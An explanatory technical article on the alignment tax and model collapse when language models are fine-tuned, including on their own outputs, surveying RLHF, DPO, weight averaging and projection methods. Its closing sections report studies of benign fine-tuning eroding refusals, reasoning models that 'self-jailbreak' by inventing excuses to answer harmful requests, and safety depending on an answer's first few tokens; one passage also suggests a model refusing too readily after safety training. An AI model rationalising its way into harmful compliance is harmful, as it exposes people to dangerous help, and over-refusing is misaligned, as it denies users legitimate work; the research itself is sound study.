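# Alignment tax and model collapse when language models are repeatedly fine-tuned on their own outputs

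## How models are trained on their own outputs, and the two concerns

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It generates text by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. For years developers trained these models almost entirely on human writing. They now also train them on text the models produced, sometimes over several rounds, so each version generates training material for the next.

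Training models on their own outputs raises two concerns. The first is the alignment tax, in which training meant to make a model helpful and safe can reduce its general ability. The second is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models progressively lose the variety or quality of the original data. Using machine-written text does not automatically cause either problem, and much depends on how the developer runs the training.

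### From pretraining to preferences

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next in the text. This teaches the model a lot about language and the world, but a model trained only to continue text does not reliably follow instructions. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

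*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict contractors' good answers to about 13,000 prompts, just as it had learned to predict web text. The next was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Models wrote competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict, as a score, how much the contractors would like an answer. Finally, the language model was trained on its own answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to favour the kinds of answer that scored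 well.

A reward model is only a rough stand-in for the people whose rankings it learned from, and a language model under pressure to raise its score can drift into odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for drifting. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

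where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model (normally the supervised model from which RLHF started) and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers y to a prompt. It is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. If training shifts that to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms); at 99% and 1% it is 0.64.

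Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the model could settle on a single high-scoring answer. But the penalty does little to protect rare answers. If training removes answers that together held 1% of the reference model's probability, and leaves the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is only about 0.01.

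The objective also has an exact solution, which is useful for thinking about repeated training. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where r(y) is the reward. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards one point apart and β equal to 1. After training, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Now let the developer repeat the procedure with the same reward, each time taking the latest model as the new reference. The factors multiply, and after five rounds the ratio is about 148 to 1. With the original model as the reference throughout, it stays at 2.7.

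Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective by a shorter road. They turned the solution round, so that the reward is written in terms of the model: up to a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, it equals β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). No separate reward model is then necessary. Given a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

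−log σ( β · log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β · log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In plain words, the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and β again governs how far the model may stray from its reference. DPO works from a fixed collection of answer pairs, whereas RLHF has the model write new answers as training goes on.

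### Where the model's own text comes in

RLHF uses a model's own answers but relies on people to judge them. Developers have since given models more of the work. They can show a model a few sample instructions, then have it write thousands more and answer them, which produces a supervised training set with very little human writing. They can also sample many answers and keep the best. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a procedure of this kind. A model writes several revisions of its first answer based on a written comment, a scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment, and the developer fine-tunes on the selected revisions.

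With AI feedback, a language model also judges the answers, comparing them against a rubric that people write. In self-distillation, the model makes predictions with the help of a hint, such as a worked example, and the developer trains it to make the same predictions without the hint.

Any of these can become a self-training loop, in which a model generates the text used to train its next version. Each pass through the loop, called a round, has four steps.

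1. Sample: a model writes instructions, answers or other text.
2. Select: a person, a program or a model decides which of it to keep, or the developer keeps everything.
3. Mix: the developer combines the new text with older data, or with none.
4. Train: the developer fine-tunes a model on the mixture, and the result does the writing in the next round.

Ouyang and colleagues note that RLHF can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the latest model's outputs, training a new reward model on them, and then training the language model again. Most of their own comparisons, however, used outputs from the supervised models.

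At the sampling step, training is on-policy if the text comes from the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from human authors, a different model, or an earlier version of the same model. The model already assigns fairly high probability to on-policy text, so learning from it tends to require smaller changes to the weights than learning from off-policy text.

At the selection step, a verifier may or may not check the text. The verifier can be a program that runs generated code, a model that grades essays, or a person who reads them. A good verifier adds information the model lacked, because it separates right answers from wrong ones. But selection also reduces the variety of the text. If the verifier gives higher scores to one style of essay, the training set will contain a larger share of that style than the model's unfiltered output, and the next model will write in that style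 more often.

The mixing step decides the fate of the older data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the source of each round's training data as a weighted blend,

p_next = a · p_model + b · p_previous + c · p_original

in which the weights a, b and c add up to one and the three terms stand for fresh model output, the data of the round before and the original data. To replace is to set a to one: every round discards all earlier data. To accumulate is to add each new batch to everything kept so far. If the batches are equal in size, the original text makes up half of the pool after one round and a tenth after nine. Its share shrinks but its quantity does not, and whatever was rare in it is still there to learn from. A developer can also hold the share of original text constant, by giving c a fixed value.

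The remaining choice, in the training step, is which weights to start from. With a reset start, each round begins from the original weights, so damage from earlier rounds can reach the new model only through the data. With a continued start, each round begins from the previous round's weights, so changes in the weights also accumulate. Whether training is on-policy depends on both the starting weights and the source of the text. A model that restarts from the original weights but learns from text generated by the previous round's model is strictly training off-policy, though people would still describe it as learning from itself.

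### The alignment tax

In its most common technical sense, the alignment tax is the drop in a model's score after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the drop on a general test suite. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measures the drop in the average score over several benchmarks. It treats the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

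Suppose a model scores 70 on general knowledge, 60 on translation, 50 on arithmetic and 40 on programming, an average of 55. After alignment training it scores 68, 54, 51 and 39, an average of 53, so the alignment tax is two points. The average doesn't show that translation fell by six points while arithmetic rose by one. Without the translation test, the measured tax would have been less than one point. The tax therefore depends on which tests are used and which model counts as "before".

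People also use the same name for a loss in the opposite direction. After a model's alignment training, a developer may fine-tune it further, for example on medical questions or its own answers, and this can make the model less helpful or less careful. When the model loses safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, "safety loss" is a clearer term. Researchers often measure safety loss by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If a model answered 5 of 100 such requests before the extra training and 20 afterwards, its compliance rate rose from 5% to 20%, but its score on a general test suite may not have changed. The two losses need different tests, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

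The term *alignment tax* originally covered much more than test scores. Wiktionary's first attested use is from 29 August 2019, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the talk *Current work in AI alignment* at the EA Global conference in San Francisco. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before the term existed, Yudkowsky had argued in *Aligning adds time* (2017) that a responsible project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every possible corner, or two years more, whichever is less.

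In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT team, later divided the alignment tax into lost performance, the expense of developing an aligned model, and the delay before release. Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it, as a more practical unit than benchmark points. If an aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%.

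An alignment tax in the narrow sense can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) emphasizes this and notes that companies adopted RLHF largely because it made their models more useful. One reader objected that work on alignment may improve AI systems on average while a safe advanced system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The objection is sound, but it concerns the tax in the broad sense. When a model is fine-tuned over several rounds, a test suite can measure only the narrow tax.

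### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by models pollute the training sets of later models, which then represent reality inaccurately. In what they call early collapse, the model loses the tails of the original distribution, which contain rare cases such as unusual words, minority opinions, and odd but correct ways of solving a problem. In late collapse, the output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. Other researchers have since used the term for different degrees and kinds of decline.

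The main cause, on their account, is finite sampling. If a phrase appears on average once in every thousand sentences, and a round samples a thousand sentences, the chance that the phrase is missing from the sample is about 37%. If it is missing, the next model only copies the frequencies in its training data, and the developer has replaced the old data, the phrase never returns. Common phrases face almost no such risk, so rare ones tend to disappear first. Real language models do more than copy frequencies, which adds two further sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. These errors can accumulate from round to round.

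Model collapse can occur without a reward or a verifier. The narrowing that the KL penalty guards against, often called mode collapse, occurs because training is designed to favour high-scoring answers. Both can occur at once when a model is repeatedly trained on a selection of its own outputs.

Researchers often track the decline with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better when the text is human writing that the model has not seen. When the original model scores text generated by its successors, low perplexity means only that the text is predictable, and a steady fall can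 be a symptom of collapse.

Output diversity, meaning how varied a model's answers are in words, structure and meaning, needs separate measures. A simple measure called distinct-2 divides the number of different two-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of two-word sequences. The answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four such sequences, three of them different, so they score 0.75. Longer samples tend to repeat more word pairs, so scores are comparable only between samples of similar length. To compare meanings, researchers use another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, which places answers with similar meanings close together. They then average the distance between pairs of embeddings. Ten paraphrases of the same advice can score high on distinct-2 but low on average embedding distance.

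## Reinforcement learning on OpenLLaMA-3B: abilities lost to alignment training

OpenAI's contractors much preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but RLHF also made the model worse on several public benchmarks, among them tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. Their remedy was to carry on pretraining during alignment. Each update combined two gradients, a gradient being the direction in which a small change to the weights improves some score fastest. One gradient raised the reward and the other raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. Training then maximises

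average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · average log π(pretraining text)

where γ sets how much the pretraining text counts. The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one step can shift the model's probabilities, and the team named the combination PPO-ptx. It recovered much of the loss without making the answers less popular, though some gaps remained.

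PPO-ptx needs the pretraining data, which most developers who build on somebody else's model do not have. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that work without it. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with three billion weights, partly because its pretraining data is public, so they could compare InstructGPT's PPO-ptx with the other methods.

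### What the model gained and lost

The researchers first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. They then aligned it with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about which of two answers is more helpful or harmless. All their comparisons use the ShareGPT-tuned model as the baseline, so the alignment tax they report excludes any abilities lost in the first stage.

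The main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning, a self-training loop with a reward model as the verifier. In each round, the current model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the current model trained on the best answer to each prompt. The improved model then generated new answers to replace the old ones, and the next round trained it further on the best of these. The full run had ten rounds.

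As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept falling, with translation falling by far the most. Common sense improved at first and then fell. The paper plots these results without exact values, but the scales indicate the approximate size of the changes. While reward runs from about 5 to nearly 7, the reading comprehension plot covers F1 scores (word overlap with the correct answer) of roughly 11 to 17, and the translation plot covers BLEU scores (overlap with a human translation) of 5 to 30. Common-sense accuracy stays within about one percentage point.

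The reward score comes from a model that Lin and colleagues trained themselves, so an increase from 5 to 7 is weaker evidence of better answers than an increase in human ratings would be.

### Averaging the weights

The remedy that did best is almost embarrassingly simple. Take the weights before RLHF, θ₀, and the weights after it, θ, and mix them:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

If a weight was 1.0 before alignment training and 2.0 after, an equal mix sets it to 1.5. Mixing requires no further training, so the developer can try many values of α with little computation.

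Suppose the model has a reward of 5 and a translation score of 30 before RLHF, and 7 and 10 afterwards. If both scores changed linearly with the weights, an equal mix of the weights from before and after RLHF would score 6 and 20, keeping half the gain in reward and half the loss in translation. Because networks are not linear, the mix might instead score 6.6 and 22, which keeps 80% of the gain in reward with only 40% of the loss in translation, the alignment tax.

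Lin and colleagues compared this trade-off with the ones that other methods offer:

- stopping RLHF early
- penalising distance from the original weights
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices
- knowledge distillation, which penalises departures from the original model's predictions

Several of these tests trained the "before" model afresh on the best answers accumulated over a whole run. All the methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward somewhat. At nearly every level of reward, averaging preserved more ability than the other methods. It also beat a stronger KL penalty in PPO.

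The researchers also tried InstructGPT's remedy, mixing in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. This beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They attribute the weaker results to the sample's poor coverage of the pretraining data. It had at most 1.6 billion tokens, little more than a thousandth of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining set, and may have contained hardly any French.

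Why should averaging work at all? The researchers offer a toy model in which a classifier relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p. The accuracy of one classifier is F((1 − p) · √n), where F is an increasing function. Average two classifiers for the same task that have m features in common, and accuracy becomes

F( (1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + m) )

If the two classifiers share all their features, m equals n and averaging changes nothing. If they share none, the quantity inside F is about 41% larger, because different features seldom fail together. If they have no answer categories in common, averaging brings no gain in this model. A language model is very different from a one-layer classifier, so the researchers use the result as an analogy. From it they predicted that averaging would help most in a network's early layers, which represent words and simple patterns that matter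 to both translation and pleasing answers.

They tested this by dividing the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the reading score. The pattern also held for models trained with PPO and DPO. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the formula is.

It also led to their own variant, heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each of three blocks its own averaging ratio α while holding the mean fixed. They sampled answers from the aligned model, kept about 2,000 high-scoring ones, and chose the ratios that made those answers as likely as possible. The variant beat using the same ratio for every block. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because having more ratios to adjust made it easier to overfit the reward.

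The exact figures in the paper come from larger models. One is Zephyr-7B-β, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had aligned with DPO. Unequal averaging raised its win rate against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as judge, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and common sense by 0.2 points. On a related model built on Google's Gemma, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. These gains are small, and the comparison omits the model before DPO, so readers cannot tell what share of the alignment tax the method recovered.

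Anyone using the method should check whether α is the weight on the aligned model or on the model before alignment. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 to reduce the tax without hurting alignment. Under the formula as printed, that gives the aligned weights only a fifth of the mix. Yet in their plots, ratios around 0.2 to 0.4 keep the reward between 6.6 and 7, close to its maximum, which makes more sense if four fifths of the mix at 0.2 came from the aligned model.

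### Removing the harmful part of each update

The problem persisted in better models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Training these models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but made their reasoning less accurate.

Averaging repairs such damage after the event. Two later methods try to prevent it by deleting the part of each update that would disturb general abilities. The first comes from Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Let the columns of a second matrix, K, be the inputs that reach the layer when the original model reads general tasks. If training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

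(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on those tasks stays exactly as it was. The changes that satisfy this condition lie in what mathematicians call the null space.

If general tasks only produced inputs of the form (x, 0) and safety training would add (3, 4) to a row of weights, the 3 would change the layer's output on general tasks, but the 4 would not, because it would always multiply zero. The projection removes the 3 and keeps the 4. Real inputs leave few directions completely unused, so Niu and colleagues also treat directions that general inputs barely use as unused. They estimated these directions from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code.

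The training was on-policy, so the model learned from its own answers. It wrote a group of answers to each of about 11,000 prompts, a safety classifier scored them, and training made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 7.5% to 0.2% on one test, HarmBench, and from 34% to 17% on another, SORRY-Bench. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. DPO on safety labels did slightly better on SORRY-Bench, at 15%, but GSM8K accuracy dropped to 62.6%. Even with the projection, the model's win rate on a test of instruction following fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

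Niu and colleagues also ran the same reinforcement learning with no protection and with the usual KL penalty. The unprotected model became safe but lost much of its general ability. The KL penalty preserved that ability but left the model much less safe, because it pulls the model back towards a less safe reference. The projected model moved further from its original weights than either of the others, so distance from those weights is a poor guide to how much a model has forgotten, and the direction of the change matters more.

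The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample. When the researchers enlarged the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the model kept more general ability but became less safe, because a larger sample leaves fewer directions in which training can change the model. The method therefore improves the trade-off between safety and general ability but doesn't remove it.

The second method, from Sun and colleagues, works on gradients instead of layer inputs. It computes the gradients of a few general objectives, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and subtracts from the safety gradient g whatever points along them:

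g_new = g − U(Uᵀg)

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the general gradients. To a first approximation, a step along g_new leaves the general objectives unchanged. The approximation goes stale as the weights move, so the method recomputes U every few steps. One or two hundred examples per objective were enough.

Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 fixed safety examples, with no text from the model itself. They included weight averaging in their comparisons, so their results show how the two remedies differ. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and higher scores are better. StrongReject and WildChat test safety, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

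| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Safety training alone | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With weight averaging | 83.3 | 36.0 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Safety training alone lowered instruction following by 24 points and general knowledge by only two. Averaging recovered more of the lost instruction following than projection did, but it also reduced safety more. The better method depends on whether the developer needs instruction following or safety more.

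The paper's headline number, a rise in the "average gain" of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.0% to 42.7% with projection, is less informative. It averages the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark on which the original model scored very low can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the original model scored 3.33%, which fell to 0.53% after ordinary safety training and to 3.03% with projection. This 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 points of the improvement in average gain. The rise in instruction following from 51.9 to 64.0 on the same model is much stronger evidence for the method.

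### Choosing the preference pairs

Some preference data does more damage than other data, and a developer can leave out the most damaging data. Kim and colleagues' selection method, BALIGN, gives each pair of answers three risk scores before DPO begins.

The first score is the reference margin, which is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token under the original model minus the rejected answer's. A large positive margin means that the model already favours the preferred answer, so training on the pair adds little. A large negative margin means that training must reverse a strong preference. Both are risky, but the researchers found positive margins worse. For Llama, they multiplied the size of positive margins by 0.75 and of negative ones by 0.25, so margins of +2 and −2 carry risks of 1.5 and 0.5. The second score is the difference in length between the two answers, since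 a large difference produces a large update that reflects length more than quality. The third is the similarity between the pair's vocabulary and that of general benchmarks. BALIGN puts the scores on a common scale, adds them with an adjustable weight on the third, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total.

To test each score separately, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by that score, split them into fifths and trained a separate model on each fifth. When they sorted by reference margin, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.08 points of general ability on the safest fifth and 3.48 on the riskiest. When they sorted by length, it lost 0.38 and 2.19. The researchers argue that updates from similar text interfere with general abilities, but the most and least similar fifths caused almost the same forgetting. The model did learn less about preferences from the most similar fifth, gaining 1.7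 points compared with 3.8 from the least similar. Vocabulary overlap seems to identify pairs that teach the model little rather than pairs that harm its general abilities.

The full results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are below. "Preference accuracy" is the share of unseen pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one.

| Training data | General ability lost (helpfulness data) | Preference accuracy | General ability lost (harmlessness data) | Preference accuracy |
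|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6% | – | 45.3% |
| All pairs | 5.35 | 65.4% | 5.42 | 53.9% |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 64.8% | 1.08 | 52.3% |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.86 | 66.3% | 0.93 | 56.1% |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoids 60% to 80% of the loss, so much of the benefit comes from training on less data. On the harmlessness pairs, BALIGN's selection hardly reduces forgetting any further, and its main advantage is that the model learns more from the same number of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 2.3 points when trained on all the helpfulness pairs, less than OpenLLaMA-3B did, and 0.4 points when trained on BALIGN's selection.

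Preference accuracy is also an odd measure of alignment. The original Llama model, which Meta had already trained to be safe, favours the preferred answer in only 45% of the harmlessness pairs, which is below chance. The measure captures agreement with this data set and is a poor guide to how the model would respond to a harmful request.

### Which models learned from their own text

These experiments differ a good deal in where their training text came from. Only some of them are self-training loops.

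| Experiment | Training text | Check on the text | Older data | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT with PPO-ptx | Own answers | Reward model | Pretraining text mixed in | Continued |
| Lin and colleagues, rejection sampling | Own answers | Reward model keeps the best of 32 | Replaced each round | Continued |
| Lin and colleagues, PPO | Own answers | Reward model | Replaced by fresh answers | Continued |
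| Lin and colleagues, DPO | Fixed pairs | Human preferences | One stage only | "Before" model |
| Niu and colleagues | Own answers | Safety classifier | Replaced by fresh answers | Continued |
| Sun and colleagues | Fixed safety data | Existing labels | One or two stages | Instruction-tuned model |
| Kim and colleagues | Fixed pairs | Human preferences and risk scores | One stage only | Instruction-tuned model |

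The models in the last two rows lost general ability without being trained on their own output, so the alignment tax does not require self-generated text. Later experiments with self-distillation suggest that on-policy training may even reduce forgetting.

### Erased or only suppressed

A model that scores lower on a test may have lost the ability, or may still have it but fail to use it on the test. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier papers that attribute forgetting to faulty routing, in which fine-tuning changes what a prompt triggers in the network. In one of them, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan propose that a model first infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the fine-tuning tasks. They recovered some seemingly lost abilities by changing the form of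 the prompt, for example by translating it into another language, which would be impossible if the weights no longer held those abilities.

Some low scores in the alignment studies may also reflect a failure to answer rather than lost knowledge. GPQA is a set of hard science questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%. After two stages of safety training with LoRA, Sun and colleagues' Llama model scored 10.3%, down from 22.9%. A model that had only forgotten its science would score higher by guessing. More likely, it often failed to choose an option, perhaps because it had learned to refuse too readily. That would fit its scores of 99.9 on StrongReject and only 16.8 on instruction following. When PPO training broke down in Lin and colleagues' study, their models suddenly declined to answer or stopped mid-sentence, which a benchmark would record as a loss of knowledge.

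This does not show that all lost abilities survive. OpenLLaMA-3B's translation ability could have been erased rather than suppressed, and the success of weight averaging cannot rule out either explanation, because averaging partly restores the old weights. A cleaner test would keep the weights fixed and vary the prompt, or retrain the model on a handful of translations and check whether the skill returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. The difference matters mainly to developers, since a suppressed ability should take much less training to restore than an erased one.

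### When alignment makes a model more useful

*The case for a negative alignment tax* holds that alignment training is often a benefit, whereas the studies so far have treated it as harmful to general ability. InstructGPT is the best example. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tax on following instructions was strongly negative when measured in extra computing, as Leike proposed, even though translation scores fell.

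The loss also seems to depend on model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the HH-RLHF data, reports that alignment training lowered small models' benchmark scores but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on questions posed without worked examples. OpenLLaMA-3B is at the small end of that range, so its losses are probably a poor guide to what a much larger model would lose.

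The more recent losses on seven- and eight-billion-weight models were measured by Niu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, who all began with models that had already been through their developers' alignment training. Their results therefore show the losses from further alignment training, on narrower data than the developers used. A model may gain a great deal from its first alignment training and still lose five points in the next. Further training does not always cause losses, however. One of the rival methods that Niu and colleagues tested, which mixes safety data with general data, raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 78.3% while making it safer on most of the tests.

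Developers can also begin alignment before fine-tuning, by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) reported that this lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more than that after DPO on the full preference data and less after DPO on BALIGN's selection, but the models and tests differ too much for a close comparison.

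## Harmless further training that weakens refusals

Alignment training can reduce a model's general ability. Training it further can also make it less safe, even when the developer means well and uses ordinary data. The developer may not notice, because scores on the new task go up.

### The first measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on data sets that teach models to follow instructions: Alpaca, which pairs everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model; Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote; and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Each run started from the chat model's weights and made one pass through the data, with no older safety data mixed in. GPT-4 then scored the answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table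 gives the share that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly, which was written by people, reduced safety nearly as much as fine-tuning on Alpaca, so this kind of safety loss does not require machine-written text. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the safety loss worse.

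Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated this on a much larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Each version was trained in a single stage on a fixed data set, usually of only 1,600 examples. The compliance rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. The seven main models were trained with LoRA, using three random seeds per data set. Their compliance rose by at least ten points in all 21 versions trained on Alpaca, 18 of those trained on Dolly and 15 of those trained on a set of programming instructions. Training on school mathematics (GSM8K) or medical exam questions mostly changed the rate by no more than a few points.

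In one model, OLMo-2-13B, however, training on GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed could move the compliance rate by as much as 26 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, where Cao and colleagues found almost none. A developer therefore cannot assume that a mathematics data set is safe because another developer used it without a loss of safety.

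### Models that reason their way past a refusal

The effect of mathematics looks much worse in models that reason before they answer, about which Cao and colleagues make no claims. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, to the models they came from. Developers including DeepSeek, Microsoft and Nvidia had trained the reasoning models on harmless material, mostly mathematics, science and code. The original models complied with less than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, while the reasoning versions complied with between 60% and 95%.

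These figures are not comparable with those from 2023. Yong and Bach counted any answer that scored above 1 out of 5, even one with a single useful detail. They also fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, which may have cut some of it off before the model reconsidered. Neither choice accounts for a gap this large between models given the same test.

The s1.1 models learned from a fixed set of 1,000 worked solutions, while UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model refused less often after training. A reward for solving mathematics problems depends only on the mathematics, so it does nothing to preserve refusals.

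Yong and Bach then read the reasoning and often found an acknowledgment that a request was harmful or illegal, followed by an excuse for answering it, such as that the user might be a researcher or that the question might be hypothetical or for a story. The user had suggested none of this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the "jailbreaks" people use to get around a model's restrictions. They searched the s1.1 training data for the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none, so the model had not simply copied the habit.

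The excuses accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so they can't explain the other 40% to 80%.

The models still seem to recognize that the requests are harmful. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the StrongREJECT requests as safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. But every request in that set is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. The models' reasoning is better evidence, because in more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had first correctly identified the request as harmful.

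To test whether the excuses affect compliance, Yong and Bach stopped s1.1-7B whenever it produced one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They measured how each version shifted the model's internal activations along two directions, one associated with complying and one with judging a request harmful. The excuses shifted activations 3.1 units towards compliance and 2.9 units away from perceived harm, while the rewritten sentences changed almost nothing. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also brought refusals back. The excuses therefore probably help cause the model to comply, at least in this model.

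### A change in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which may explain why harmless training can affect refusals. They measured the KL divergence between the predictions of an aligned model and those of its unaligned original at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

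Starting a model's answer with a few words of refusal can prevent most harmful answers. Llama-2-7B without any safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I cannot" reduced the share to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

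Safety training therefore has a shortcut that ordinary methods do little to prevent. People do not write example answers that start to help with a crime and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a bad opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

Such safety is fragile. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and finishes it with probability 0.9 once started, so the full answer appears about once in 1,100 tries. If later training teaches the model nothing harmful but raises the probability of starting to 0.3, the full answer appears 27% of the time.

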